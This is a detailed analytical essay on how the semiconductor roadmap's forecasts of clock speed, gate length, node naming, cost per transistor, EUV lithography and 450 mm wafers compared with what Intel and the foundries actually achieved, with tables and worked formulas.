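This calculation assumes that the chip switches as much capacitance per cycle as the 2001 edition's chip did and loses no power to leakage. Leakage would lower the result, and a chip that switched less capacitance could run faster. The 2007 edition's design chapter reported that the power of real processors had settled at about 120 W because of the cost of packages and cooling. At 120 W, the same calculation gives 3.0 GHz.

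All the numbers needed to calculate the 4.9 GHz result were in print once the 2005 edition was out, yet that edition's clock row still gave 39.7 GHz for 2016. The result is close to the roughly 4 GHz that desktop chips reached, but partly by luck. Using the switched capacitance from the 2005 edition's own entry for 2005 gives 11.7 GHz. With either capacitance value, an outsider doing this simple arithmetic would have come much closer than the roadmap did.

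### How the tables stopped agreeing with each other

The power formula can also test whether an edition's rows are consistent. Rearranged as *C* = *P* / (*V*² × *f*), it gives the switched capacitance implied by each set of voltage, power and clock speed. The last two columns of the table show this capacitance in nanofarads, first for the edition's own year and then for 2016. These figures are rough because the roadmap's voltages are rounded.

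| Edition | Voltage, 2016 | Power limit, 2016 | Clock, 2016 | Implied capacitance, own year | Implied capacitance, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.4 V | 288 W | 28.8 GHz | 64 | 63 |
| 2003 | 0.8 V | 288 W | 39.7 GHz | 35 | 11 |
| 2005 | 0.8 V | 198 W | 39.7 GHz | 27 | 8 |
| 2007 | 0.8 V | 198 W | 9.2 GHz | 33 | 34 |

In 2001 the roadmap's projections for clock speed, voltage and power were consistent. Clock speed was to rise 17-fold in fifteen years at little more than twice the power, which was possible if the voltage fell as planned. In 2003 the committee doubled the voltage it projected for 2016, raised the projected clock speed, and kept the same power limit. This could work only if the processor of 2016 switched a third as much capacitance as the processor of 2003. In 2005 the committee also lowered the power limit but did not change the projected clock speed. It did not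 make the clock speed consistent with the voltage and power projections until 2007.

A fall in switched capacitance is possible, because much of a processor is memory, which switches rarely, and designers can leave parts of the logic idle. But in the same editions, the chip's area stayed constant and its number of transistors doubled with every generation, which would normally raise the capacitance. The notes under the clock and power tables do not mention a plan to reduce switching.

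The way the tables were compiled probably explains this. According to a note in the 2005 edition, the clock row was calculated from the speed of a single transistor, which the process-integration group supplied, and a fixed number of transistor delays per step. When the forecast transistor speed rose, so did the forecast clock speed, and nobody had to check the power table to fill in the row. This is the same weakness of mechanically linked rows, except that here the problem was that the clock row had no link to power.

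For an outsider, checking a roadmap's rows against each other is more useful than reading any one row. It requires only the physics that connects the rows, not inside knowledge. In 2003, this check showed that at least one of three forecasts had to be wrong, but not which one. A reader could just as well have concluded that cooling would improve, or that the chips of 2016 would mostly sit idle.

### What the committee knew about clocks

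The committee did expect clock speeds to rise more slowly, but for a different reason. According to the design chapter of the 2007 edition, clock speeds had doubled each generation because transistors became about 1.4 times faster and designers gained another factor of about 1.4 through pipelining, which divides the processor's work into shorter steps.

Engineers measure the length of a step in inverter delays, the time a simple logic gate takes to switch a standard load. A step took 32 delays in the 180 nm generation and 24 to 26 in the 130 nm generation. It could not keep shrinking, because storing the result at the end of each step takes two or three delays however short the step is, and a clean clock pulse needs at least six to eight. The committee therefore fixed the step at 12 delays. After that, clock speed could rise only as fast as transistors sped up, about 17% a year.

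The committee reasoned soundly about a real limit and predicted a slowdown. If a generation takes two years, doubling the clock each generation means growth of 41% a year, so a fall to 17% would have been noticeable. But at 17% a year, clock speed would still grow elevenfold in fifteen years. The committee foresaw the end of one source of faster clocks and assumed that the other would continue.

Nickel found three reasons against continued doubling in the roadmap's 2001 edition and four in the 2003 and 2005 editions. The roadmap added the chip's maximum power to the list only in 2007, when clock speeds had been flat for about three years. Nickel found this delay very puzzling because engineers had long been writing about the problem. In his 1995 textbook on digital circuits, Jan Rabaey warned that power was becoming the dominant concern and that no new technology was in sight to relieve it.

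The omission was not quite complete. One of the older reasons was that affordable packages could not handle the heat of very deep pipelines. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) goes further, treating power as a strong limit on processor size because a package could not cool much more logic. It also lists "flat to decreasing" power among the computer market's demands. But in the main tables of the same edition, the power of a high-performance chip rises from 130 W to 288 W.

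That chapter even includes the remedy of using several cores, each a complete processing unit. It models processors this way from the 130 nm generation onwards and doubles the number of cores with each generation, partly because a mix of general and specialised cores makes power easier to manage. The design group thus understood in 2001 that heat was a constraint and that several cores were a way to manage it. It applied this to the area and layout of the chip but did not lower the projected clock speed.

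The clock forecast therefore counts as a missed stall. The last editions before the stall forecast faster growth in clock speed than earlier editions had, and the 2005 edition did not lower the forecast even though clock speed had already levelled off. Marking the 39.7 GHz entry red would be a poor defence of the forecast. Red meant that nobody yet knew how to make such a chip, which was also true of many entries that the industry later reached. Readers could not have learned from the marking that the voltage and power rows of the same edition already ruled out that speed.

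### From 17% to 8%

In 2007 the ITRS committee cut its projected growth in clock speed from about 17% to about 8% a year. It gave two reasons in a footnote: growth had recently been slowing, and designers would have to give up some speed to keep power below about 200 W per chip. The revision was therefore partly a response to a slowdown that had already begun.

The process-integration group kept its target of 17% annual growth in transistor speed. Under the roadmap's projections, transistors would be almost eleven times as fast in 2022 as in 2007, but the clock would be only three times as fast. The difference makes some sense, because a transistor that is faster than the clock requires can run at a lower voltage and save power. But a reader who followed the transistor row would have seen no sign of the stall.

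Even growth of 8% a year was too optimistic, as it would have more than tripled the clock speed by 2022, to 14.3 GHz. At fixed power and switching capacitance, the clock speed can rise only as fast as the square of the voltage falls, so it cannot rise at all if the voltage stays constant. Growth of 8% a year requires the voltage to fall by nearly 4% a year. The 2007 table has roughly this decline, from 1.1 V to 0.65 V in fifteen years. The committee had made the table's rows consistent by tying the clock speed to a voltage forecast that was itself too optimistic.

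Chip makers could also use the power they saved to add cores. Two cores switch about twice as much capacitance as one, so at the same voltage and clock speed they need about twice the power. Under a fixed power limit, each added core therefore leaves less power for raising the clock speed, and from the mid-2000s the industry mostly chose to add cores.

Later editions lowered their forecasts of clock-speed growth further. The ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009) states that faster clocks on a single core could no longer meet the needs of network equipment. It models a chip for that market with a fixed area and a 30 W limit, in which the clock speed of each core rises by 5% a year and the number of cores by 40%. By Nickel's reading, the 2011 edition lowered clock-speed growth for processors to about 4% a year, but the ITRS also changed how it measured clock speed, so that edition's figures are not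 directly comparable with those in the table above.

The roadmap took three full editions, from 2007 to 2011, to cut expected growth from 17% to 4%, and the true rate was still lower for most of that time. Forecasters often correct this way when a trend ends, treating each shortfall as a partial slowdown and projecting growth from the new, lower starting point. A single cut in a roadmap is therefore weak evidence that the new number is right, and may be a sign that more cuts will follow.

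### From clock rate to throughput

Each full edition from these years opens with a list of the trends that had made the industry successful, with an example of each. In the 2001 and 2005 ITRS, the example for "Speed" is the processor's clock rate in GHz. The 2007 ITRS, which also cut the clock forecast, replaced that example with "Microprocessor throughput".

Throughput, the total work a processor completes in a given time, is arguably a better measure than clock frequency for most buyers. In all these editions, the committee described performance as clock frequency multiplied by the number of instructions completed per clock cycle, and a designer can improve either.

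But throughput can rise while a single task gets no faster. Four cores complete four separate tasks in the time one core takes to complete one. If a tenth of a single program must run in sequence, four cores make it only about three times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. People who depended on such programs lost a great deal when clock speeds stalled, and the new measure does not show this loss.

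In the 2009 chapter on network chips, the performance figure is the number of cores multiplied by their clock speed and by the clock speed of the specialised engines beside them. At the stated growth rates, this product rises about a thousandfold in sixteen years, with a factor of roughly 220 from the number of cores and about 2.2 from each clock speed. The product counts the gain in frequency twice, so it is not a rate of work in any ordinary sense.

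The roadmap failed to foresee the stall in clock speed, and its summary later masked it. The first page listed the same six trends in 2007 as in 2001, including speed, so someone who read only that list would have had no reason to suspect that one had stalled. A careful reader would have seen the change further into the 2007 edition, where the text beside the clock row in the tables described "a significant slowing" in the growth of frequency and explained that design and software would now supply the gains in performance.

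### Failed forecasts or ambitious targets?

Igor Markov, in his 2014 review of the limits to computation, blames the failed clock forecasts on the roadmap's reliance on unproven solutions.

This criticism fits the 2001 edition well. Its forecast of 28.8 GHz depended on a 0.4 V supply, which in turn required tolerating a thousandfold increase in leakage, and nobody knew how to do that. The criticism is too mild for the 2003 and 2005 editions. By then the committee had given up the low voltage but still raised the forecast clock speed, without stating even an unproven solution.

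These numbers can be defended as targets rather than predictions. Nickel asked several people in the industry whether the 2007 revisions showed a failure to predict the end of faster clocks, or only how ambitious the targets had been until missing them became inevitable. Most of those who replied explained the technical causes. Only Dennard addressed the question. He wrote that predicting the future is difficult and that "betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game", and he declined to judge between "wishful thinking" and "hard facts".

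Chipmakers had outpaced the forecasts of the 1990s, and warnings of a stall had proved false, so the committee had good reason to distrust pessimists. But those pessimists had been wrong about miniaturization, which is what Moore's Law describes. Clock speed depended on Dennard's scaling rule, which was failing while Moore's Law continued.

Nickel also points out, in reply to Dennard, that the incentives were lopsided, and that the rational bet depends on the payoffs as well as the odds. If the roadmap's clock target is too high, researchers spend some money on transistors that are faster than anyone needs. If it is too low, the industry may miss a speed it could have reached. A high target was therefore the safer mistake for the committee, but the more expensive one for a software firm that wrote a slow program in 2003 and counted on 15 GHz processors to run it in 2010.

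Treating the roadmap's figures as targets can excuse a number that was too ambitious, but it cannot explain the 2005 edition's figure for 2005, because nobody needs a target for the current year. It also cannot explain why targets for the same chip contradicted each other. The industry could aim for either 39.7 GHz or 198 W at 0.8 V, but aiming for both required a plan to switch far less of the chip. A research manager who took the frequency, power and voltage rows at face value would not have known to work on that problem.

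## 2007–2016: gate length, node names and cost per transistor

The clock forecasts relied on ever faster transistors, which the ITRS committee expected to get partly by shortening the gate. With a shorter gate, electrons have less distance to cross and there is less capacitance to charge, so the transistor switches faster. In 2001 the committee forecast that the physical gate length of a fast processor would fall from 65 nm to 9 nm by 2016. Its 2007 forecast for 2016 was still 9 nm.

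The agreement between those editions is not independent confirmation. According to a note in the 2007 ITRS, the targets had not changed since 2003, and the committee had only extended the series to 2022, when gates were supposed to reach 4.5 nm.

The table compares the forecasts with the shortest logic gate lengths that Intel reported for each new generation, all in nanometres. The figures for the 2008 update come from *Roadmap for 22 nm and beyond* (Iwai, 2009), a review by a device physicist at the Tokyo Institute of Technology.

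| Year | 2007 edition | 2008 update | 2009 edition | 2013 edition | 2015 edition | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 25 | 32 | – | – | – | 35 |
| 2009 | 20 | 27 | 29 | – | – | 30 |
| 2011 | 16 | 22 | 24 | – | – | 26–30 |
| 2014 | 11 | 16 | 18 | 18 | – | about 20 |
| 2015 | 10 | – | 17 | 17 | 24 | – |
| 2017 | 8 | – | 14 | 14 | 18 | – |
| 2019 | 6 | – | 12 | 12 | 14 | about 18 |
| 2021 | 5 | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | – |

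Intel's gates in 2007 were 40% longer than the 2007 edition listed for that year, and no shorter than those of the previous generation in 2005. As with clock speed, checking the products on sale would have revealed the error.

Heat probably stopped gates from getting shorter, just as it stopped clocks from getting faster. When a gate is very short, the voltage at the far end of the channel starts to pull charge through even while the transistor is off. This leakage was worth accepting while buyers paid for higher clock speeds. Once heat limited the clock, a shorter gate still increased leakage, but the chip could not fully use the added speed. Engineers could also raise the current without shortening the gate, by using strained silicon and high-k insulators.

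### The 2008 revision

The committee corrected the series a year later. Iwai writes that the old trend had been too aggressive even for the most advanced companies, and that the update delayed it by about three years in the near term and five in the long term. For example, the 2007 edition projected 20 nm gates in 2009, and the update moved them to 2012.

The delay grows over time because the committee also slowed the projected rate of shrinkage. Gates would now shrink to 0.71 times their length every 3.8 years instead of every three, or about 8.6% a year instead of 10.8%. At that rate, gate length would fall from 32 nm in 2007 to 9 nm in about 2021, five years after the date listed in the tables since 2001.

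Controlling gate length precisely enough for the 22 nm generation had been marked red, meaning that no solution was known. Iwai reports that these cells turned white and yellow in the update because it specified a longer gate, which is easier to control. Nobody had solved the original problem, so a reader who compares only the colours between editions would mistake the change for progress. The numbers in the cells need checking too.

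The committee also delayed the thinning of the gate insulator, at the same pace as gate length, and postponed multi-gate transistors by four years, since transistors with longer gates could work without them. Iwai concluded that companies could make 22 nm chips, due in 2011 or 2012, with ordinary flat transistors. Intel instead used multi-gate transistors with fins in its 22 nm chips in 2011. The large contract manufacturers (foundries) followed in 2014 and 2015, so the postponed date matched their schedule better than Intel's.

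Iwai expected further delays because the recession had led every chip company except Intel to cut research spending sharply. The next edition moved the series back by roughly another year, and the committee then left it unchanged again. In the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition IRC Overview* (2013), the charts of memory and logic density are dated 2013, but the chart of gate lengths is from 2011.

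Like gate length, the targets for the insulators between a chip's wires slipped repeatedly. Insulators with a lower dielectric constant let signals travel faster, but Iwai found that almost every new edition had put off this improvement. After several such delays, an outsider could reasonably have added a few years to whatever date the latest edition gave.

### The forecast that shrinking would end

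The eventual warning came from a different method, which the committee adopted with the 2013 edition. It had a group at Purdue University simulate future transistors from the physics of their atoms and electrons. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2015 Edition More Moore* (2015) reports that the current through a transistor would rise for only a few more years and then fall, partly because of the lower supply voltage. In channels shorter than 10 nm, electrons would also tunnel straight from one end to the other, making the transistor harder to turn off. The projected improvement in transistor speed dropped to about 4% a year, from 17% in earlier editions.

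The 2013 roadmap still projected that gate length would shrink smoothly to about 5 nm in 2028, well into the range where the simulations showed the benefit disappearing. The committee did not change this until 2015, when it projected a constant 10 nm from 2021 onwards.

According to the 2015 chapter, there would be "no room left" to shorten the gate after 2020, because of limits on fin and contact width. A gate controls a fin well only if the fin is thin compared with the gate's length, so a shorter gate needs a thinner fin, which is harder to make uniformly. The contact, which brings current to the transistor, has to fit between neighbouring gates, so if the gates move closer together, the contact must become narrower and its resistance rises.

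The chapter is inconsistent about this. Its list of challenges for 2023 to 2030 still includes gates shrinking below 10 nm, perhaps because that passage is left over from an earlier edition.

Press reports described the forecast more broadly and in more economic terms. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016), relaying an article in IEEE Spectrum, reported that by 2021 it would no longer be economical to make transistors smaller, although manufacturers could still raise density by stacking them. A commentary on SemiWiki also stressed the cost of going below 10 nm, and pointed out how much more pessimistic the committee had become in two years. But the 2015 chapter's limits for the gate are geometric, and it expects transistor scaling in general to become ineffective or very costly only after 2030.

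Like the warning of a wall at 100 nm, "Transistors may stop shrinking" conflates two quantities, here the length of a transistor's gate and the area the transistor takes up. That area can shrink while the gate stays the same length, if neighbouring transistors move closer together. The chapter in which gates stop getting shorter also sets a goal of more than halving circuit area every two to three years.

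The forecast was right about the kind of stall, but its numbers were wrong. Intel's gates shortened by only about 2% a year between 2014 and 2019, so the trend there had practically stopped before the 2015 edition appeared, at nearly twice the forecast length. The foundries had more room to shorten theirs. According to SemiWiki, "16 nm" and "14 nm" phone chips had gates of about 34 nm in 2016. The foundries' gates kept shortening for some years but were probably still longer than 10 nm in the early 2020s.

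This stall counts as anticipated for the foundries, which had several years' warning, but the warning came too late for Intel. In both cases it came from a model that could show an end to the trend, after fifteen years of extrapolating the old curve had given no warning.

The committee was too early in predicting the next design, in which the gate completely surrounds the channel. HPCwire reported that the committee expected the industry to start moving to this design around 2019, and the chapter itself projected that existing designs would last until the end of 2020. Samsung was the first to put the new design into production, in 2022. The 2022 edition of the IRDS (IEEE, 2022) kept 2025 as the target for logic's transition to three dimensions, but logic transistors stacked on top of each other had not reached volume production by then.

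### What "22 nm" measured

Readers who did not follow the tables mostly knew chip generations by their node names. According to Iwai, until about the 350 nm generation the name matched the half-pitch, the gate length and the wire width, which were all about the same. Makers then learned to thin the gate after printing it, and chose names a few generations ahead of their half-pitch on the grounds that their gates were much smaller. By the 45 nm generation the name matched neither the half-pitch nor the gate length, and Iwai calls it "just a commercial name".

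He noticed that the 2008 update happened to give a gate length of 22 nm for the start of the 22 nm generation, and he expected node names and gate lengths to stay close after that. They diverged because gate lengths shrank slowly while the number in the node name kept falling by about 30% each generation.

The next table gives Intel's published dimensions in nanometres. Gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next. The density figures, in millions of transistors per square millimetre, use a formula that Intel promoted in 2017. It averages the densities of two common types of circuit in the densest available layout.

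| Name | Volume production | Gate pitch | Half-pitch of tightest wires | Half-pitch forecast in 2007 edition | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 2007 | 160 | 80 | 68 | 3.3 |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 113 | 56 | 52 | 7.5 |
| 22 nm | 2011 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 15.3 |
| 14 nm | 2014 | 70 | 26 | 28 | 37.5 |
| 10 nm | 2019 | 54 | 18 | 16 | 101 |

In the 22 nm generation, the finest wires had a half-pitch of 40 nm and the shortest gates were 26 nm long. In the 14 nm generation, the half-pitch was 26 nm and the shortest gates were about 20 nm long.

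The 2007 edition forecast half-pitch well, even twelve years ahead. From 2009 to 2019, its forecasts were within about an eighth of the half-pitch of Intel's tightest wires. (This comparison makes them look slightly more accurate than they were, because they describe the lowest layer of wiring and Intel's tightest wires were sometimes in the layer above.) But the same edition was wrong about gate length even for 2007, and its forecast for 2014 was little more than half of Intel's actual gate length. So it makes little sense to ask whether a whole edition was accurate.

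### Did the names hide a stall?

If node names had been true lengths and everything had shrunk in proportion, density would have risen 20-fold from 45 nm to 10 nm, the square of the reduction in length. By Intel's own measure, it rose about 31-fold. On this evidence, density rose more than the node names implied, although real processors are less dense than Intel's formula suggests because they also contain less tightly packed circuits.

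The node names did not show the slowdown in density scaling. Density doubled about every two years between 2007 and 2014, but took about three and a half years to double between 2014 and 2019. Judged by name alone, the step from "14 nm" to "10 nm" looks like any other.

Some processes also got a new name when density had barely changed. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC followed its 20 nm process with a 16 nm one that added fins to the transistors but kept the same 64 nm wire pitch. If the names were lengths, the 16 nm process would fit 56% more transistors in the same area, but the real gain was small. The chips were faster, however, and used less power.

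A later example is closer to masking in the full sense. The basic memory cell in TSMC's main 3 nm process has an area of 0.021 µm², the same as in its 5 nm process. Logic circuits did become denser, but a designer whose chip was mostly memory saved little area by moving to 3 nm. In the period that Iwai reviewed, each generation had shrunk the memory cell to between half and two-thirds of its previous area, from 0.57 µm² at 65 nm to 0.1 µm² in experimental 22 nm chips.

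### Progress by other means

The area of a logic circuit is roughly its width in gate pitches multiplied by its height in wire pitches. Between Intel's 45 nm and 10 nm generations, smaller gate and wire pitches reduced the area about 13-fold, and designs that needed fewer pitches reduced it by a further factor of 2.3. Fins helped designers use fewer pitches. Current flows along the sides of a fin as well as its top, so a tall fin carries more current for the area it covers, and each transistor can use fewer fins.

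A claim of continued progress can be true even when one dimension stops shrinking. Engineers kept the gate near 20 nm but made chips denser and more efficient by moving the gates closer together and making the fins taller. The ITRS committee counted such gains as equivalent scaling. Its 2007 glossary includes both three-dimensional structures and new materials in the term, and describes these improvements as occurring alongside continued shrinking and making it possible.

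The word "equivalent" does not specify what the gain is equivalent to. Strained silicon can increase current as a shorter gate would, but it does not make the transistor smaller. Tom Conte, then a recent president of the IEEE Computer Society, objected in an interview quoted by HPCwire that the industry had been getting more transistors since 2005, but "they're really not all that much better".

The committee also broadened the term. Elsewhere in the 2007 edition, it expected the number of transistors and memory bits per chip to grow more slowly, and called for "equivalent" productivity gains from packages, circuit boards and whole-system design to compensate. With a definition that broad, almost any improvement in a computer can count as scaling, so no measurement could show that scaling has ended. The claim that scaling continues can be tested only if those making it name the quantity they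 expect to improve, such as transistors per square millimetre or energy per operation, and give a rate.

### The 29% assumption

The committee's tables showed the cost of a transistor or memory bit falling by 29% a year until 2022. This rate follows from the rule that customers should get twice as many functions for the same price every two years. Halving the cost of a function every two years means multiplying it by the square root of one half, or 0.71, each year. Before 1999, the industry had achieved nearly the same rate by offering four times as many functions every three years at 1.4 times the price.

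The ITRS committee openly described the 29% as an economic driver of the industry and used it to set the cost rows. It called the result a guideline to the market's "tops-down" needs, which it had worked out independently of chip size and density. It derived the starting values from average selling prices rather than factory costs, subtracting an assumed profit margin of 35% for memory and 60% for processors. The publications it cited for the historical trend date from 1994 to 1996.

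In such a model, the cost in any future year is

cost in year *t* = cost in 2007 × 0.71^(*t* − 2007)

Nothing in this formula depends on the price of equipment, the number of manufacturing steps or the share of chips that work. All of them could get worse and the forecast would stay the same. The model therefore cannot warn that the trend is ending, because its makers have assumed that it continues. A forecast that could give a warning would start from

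cost per transistor = cost of silicon per mm² / (transistors per mm² × share of working chips)

where the cost of silicon includes all the processing. If density doubles every three years, as the committee expected for processors after 2010, and the cost of silicon stays constant, the cost per transistor falls by about 21% a year. If the cost of silicon also doubles in those three years, it does not fall at all.

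The memory tables of the 2007 edition show how much the two approaches differed. They list a 93 mm² DRAM chip for both 2007 and 2016. Multiplying the number of bits by the "affordable" cost per bit gives about $21 for the packaged chip in 2007 and about $7 in 2016. Manufacturers would have had to produce the same area of silicon, with much finer features, for a third of the money. Yet according to the text beside the table, the cost per area had historically been roughly constant, and the industry had relied on growing investment in research and equipment to keep up.

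In a related error, the glossary states that if functions double only every three years, the cost of a chip must stay flat to meet the 29% requirement. The cost would have to fall by about 11% a year, since a flat cost is enough only when functions double every two years. The committee may have kept the wording from a time when it still expected the faster rate.

The committee wrote that customers resisted even moderate price increases and that transistor counts would grow more slowly. But the cost row did not reflect these pressures, and other analysts could easily copy the row without the text.

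The goals in the 2015 chapter were less ambitious. They allowed the cost of a processed wafer, the disc of silicon on which many chips are made together, to rise by up to 25% per generation. The cost of a given circuit was to fall by 35–40% per generation, or about 13–23% a year if a generation lasts two to three years. These were still goals, but they did include the cost of the silicon.

### Whether transistors stopped getting cheaper after 28 nm

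The foundries' 28 nm generation, which reached volume production in 2011, was the last they could print mostly with single exposures. The lithography tools meant to print finer patterns were late, so for the tightest layers of the 20 nm generation, foundries had to split each pattern in two and expose the wafer twice, which added steps and cost.

By 2012, the chip designer Nvidia had complained that TSMC's prices for 20 nm wafers would cancel most of the saving from smaller transistors. In 2014, Handel Jones of the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a logic gate would cost slightly more at 20 nm than at 28 nm, and even more at 16 or 14 nm. Almost ten years later, Milind Shah of Google presented a chart in which the price of 100 million gates had stayed roughly flat since 28 nm.

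Intel disagreed. William Holt, who ran its manufacturing, told investors in 2013 and 2014 that the cost of silicon per square millimetre was rising faster than before, but that transistor density was rising faster still, so the cost per transistor kept falling at about the historical rate.

None of them was neutral. Nvidia was negotiating over prices, and Intel wanted investors to believe that it was ahead of the foundries. Jones's estimates came from a private model that outsiders could not check in detail.

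Both accounts can be largely true, because they describe different companies and different quantities. Intel increased its density about 2.5-fold between 22 nm and 14 nm. Even if its silicon had cost 50% more per square millimetre, each transistor would have cost about 39% less. The foundries' step from 20 nm to 16 nm added little density, so almost any rise in wafer prices made transistors more expensive. Intel was also reporting its own costs, while Nvidia and Google pay prices that include the foundry's profit.

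A 16 nm transistor with a fin does more work per watt than a flat 28 nm one, so a customer could pay the same for each transistor and still get cheaper computing. This gave firms a good reason to move to the new generations, but it does not show that the cost per transistor fell.

Because foundry contracts are confidential, it is hard to tell whether the cost per transistor was flat or falling slowly. It is much clearer that the 29% annual decline ended for the foundries' customers. TSMC went from 28 nm to 7 nm in about seven years, and by its own claims density rose six- or sevenfold. At 29% a year, the cost of a transistor would have fallen 11-fold in that time. The price of silicon per unit area would have had to drop by roughly 40% to make up the difference, but it rose. The cost row therefore counts as a missed stall, because it continued the old rate of decline through 2022, the end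 of the table.

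## 1997–2019: extreme ultraviolet lithography, 450 mm wafers and flash memory

By the time foundries reached the limit of single exposures at 28 nm, the tools meant to take over, which print with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, were already late. Intel had brought several companies together in 1997 to fund their development. The ITRS tables also depended on silicon wafers growing from 300 mm to 450 mm across, and on ever smaller cells for flash memory, which keeps its data without power. EUV reached production years behind schedule, and 450 mm wafers never reached it. Flash makers stopped shrinking their cells and stacked them instead.

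### Why EUV was hard

A lithography tool projects the pattern on a mask onto a wafer coated with resist, a material that changes where light hits it. The smallest half-pitch it can print in one exposure is

half-pitch = *k*₁ × *λ* / *NA*

where *λ* is the wavelength and *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. The factor *k*₁ depends on the mask, the illumination and the resist, and cannot go below 0.25. The best optical tools use a wavelength of 193 nm and put water between the lens and the wafer, which raises *NA* to 1.35. At a *k*₁ of 0.28 they print 40 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so a tool with an *NA* of only 0.33 can print 16 nm at an easier *k*₁ of 0.4.

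Glass and air absorb EUV light, so the tools work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror loses about 30% of the light, and after ten of them less than 3% is left, so the source has to be very bright. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2009 Edition Lithography* (2009) called for more than 180 W. According to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition Lithography* (2013), developers had reported sources of 40 to 55 W, but a pilot tool was processing only two or three wafers an hour, whereas optical tools process more than 200.

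The resist made the shortage of light worse. An EUV photon carries about 14 times the energy of a 193 nm photon, so the same dose of energy contains about one-fourteenth as many photons. With so few photons, random variation in where they land roughens the edges of lines. A less sensitive resist gives smoother lines because it needs more light, but the extra light takes longer to deliver and slows a tool that is already too slow.

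EUV masks are mirrors too, and a bump 3 nm high beneath the reflective coating can spoil the printed pattern. In 2009 nobody had equipment that could find such small defects. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Lithography* (2011) repeats that 2009 statement almost word for word. It also repeats that the main EUV problems had stayed the same for the "5 years" people had tracked them, although two more years had passed. The repetition may be due to careless editing, but it suggests that the group had little progress to describe.

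The group seems to have become less certain about the choice of light source. In 2009 it wrote that the preferred method had changed within two years from an electrical discharge to a laser, but in 2011 it described the choice between them as still open.

### Six years of slip in twelve

TSMC and Samsung began volume production with EUV in 2019, according to Patsnap's *Why EUV Lithography is Critical for Future Semiconductor Devices*. The table compares that year with the dates in five roadmap editions.

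| Edition | EUV expected in production | Years ahead | Slip since the edition above | Years too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2010 | 9 | – | 9 |
| 2003 | 2013 | 10 | 3 years in 2 | 6 |
| 2009 | 2013 | 4 | none in 6 | 6 |
| 2011 | 2014 | 3 | 1 year in 2 | 5 |
| 2013 | 2016 | 3 | 2 years in 2 | 3 |

These dates do not all mean the same thing. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* states that optical printing would fall short at 45 nm, due in 2010, and names EUV as one possible replacement. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition Lithography* allows for a replacement in 2010, "although more likely later", and lists EUV first for 2013. The 2009 and 2011 dates depend on masks, resists and sources all being ready, and the 2011 chapter gives 2015 for processors. The 2013 date is the earliest the ITRS group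 thought possible, and it applies only to contact holes, the small holes that connect one layer to the next.

The chart in the 2009 chapter implied a later date for EUV than the text did. The ITRS group ranked the options for each generation by probability and put optical double patterning ahead of EUV at 32 nm. It ranked EUV first only at 22 nm, which DRAM was due to reach in about 2016. The chart's date was three years too early, compared with six for the text.

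*Key decisions on EUV introduction delayed* (2013) reports that in October 2013 the new head of the toolmaker ASML told investors that its main customers had put off choosing between EUV and multiple patterning by six to nine months. They had drawn up plans that allowed for either. ASML did not demonstrate a 250 W source until 2017, two years before volume production.

### How optical printing kept going

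Multiple patterning lets a tool limited to a 40 nm half-pitch make finer lines. One version, which foundries adopted at 20 nm, uses two exposures, each with its own mask. Another prints a set of ridges, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the ridges. Each ridge leaves two walls of film, which doubles the number of lines and halves the pitch. Repeating the process gives four lines for each original ridge and a half-pitch of about 10 nm. All the lines must run in one direction, and the factory needs further exposures to cut them into useful lengths.

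The lithography group kept moving the end of optical printing to smaller sizes and later years.

| Edition | Where known optical methods would fall short | Year due | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45 nm | 2010 | 9 |
| 2003 | 32 nm | 2013 | 10 |
| 2009 | below 23 nm | 2017 | 8 |
| 2011 | below 11 nm | 2020 | 9 |

Over ten years, the date slipped by ten years. Here the slip was good news, because EUV could be late without stopping the trend in half-pitch. The warnings for 45 and 32 nm were false alarms, like the earlier ones about printing with light.

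In 2003 the ITRS group listed a new 157 nm wavelength as its first option for 45 nm and treated water immersion as an uncertain alternative. Toolmakers never brought 157 nm into production, and by 2013 the group had ruled it out because nobody had a suitable immersion fluid or lens material for it. Immersion at 193 nm, together with multiple patterning, kept the industry on schedule instead.

In 2009 the ITRS group estimated that double patterning cost about twice as much as a single exposure for the same layer, and that its two masks cost about 1.5 times as much as one. The group expected EUV to be cheaper overall, mostly because its masks would be simpler to make, but it calculated this for a product that uses only 5,000 wafers per set of masks. Memory makers and large processor firms use each set of masks for far more wafers, so for them the saving on masks matters less and the speed of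 the tool matters more.

Contact holes were the worst case. Splitting a set of parallel lines between two masks halves the pitch, but splitting a square grid of holes reduces it by only 29%, to 1/√2 of its original value. Halving the pitch of the holes takes four exposures. This gives four times as many holes per unit of area, so the number of exposures per hole does not fall, and smaller holes stop being cheaper. The group expected this layer to need three or four exposures by 2016 and more than four by 2019. This would explain why it saw contact holes as the first use for EUV.

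Density kept rising even though EUV was late. TSMC's first 7 nm chips, in 2018, did not use EUV, and neither did Intel's 10 nm generation. Intel had planned that generation for 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. Its chief executive blamed part of the delay on layers that needed four, five or even six patterning steps, so the lateness of EUV probably contributed to Intel's slowdown.

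### What a 450 mm wafer would have saved

A wafer 450 mm across has (450/300)² = 2.25 times the area of a 300 mm wafer and carries at least 2.25 times as many chips. If processing it costs *m* times as much, then

saving per chip = 1 − *m* / 2.25

Moving from 200 mm to 300 mm wafers increased the area of each wafer by a factor of 2.25, the same increase as from 300 mm to 450 mm. In 2001 the ITRS set a target of cutting the cost per chip by at least 30%. A factory could meet that target while spending up to 58% more on each wafer. If it spent 30% more, each chip would cost 42% less.

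Exposure is the exception, because a lithography tool prints a wafer one small field at a time and needs about 2.25 times as long for 2.25 times the area. If lithography is a third of the cost of a wafer and rises in proportion to area, while all the other steps cost 1.3 times as much, the saving falls from 42% to 28%. If multiple patterning raises lithography to half the cost, the saving falls to 21%. The late arrival of EUV probably weakened the case for larger wafers, since it left chip makers with more exposures per wafer.

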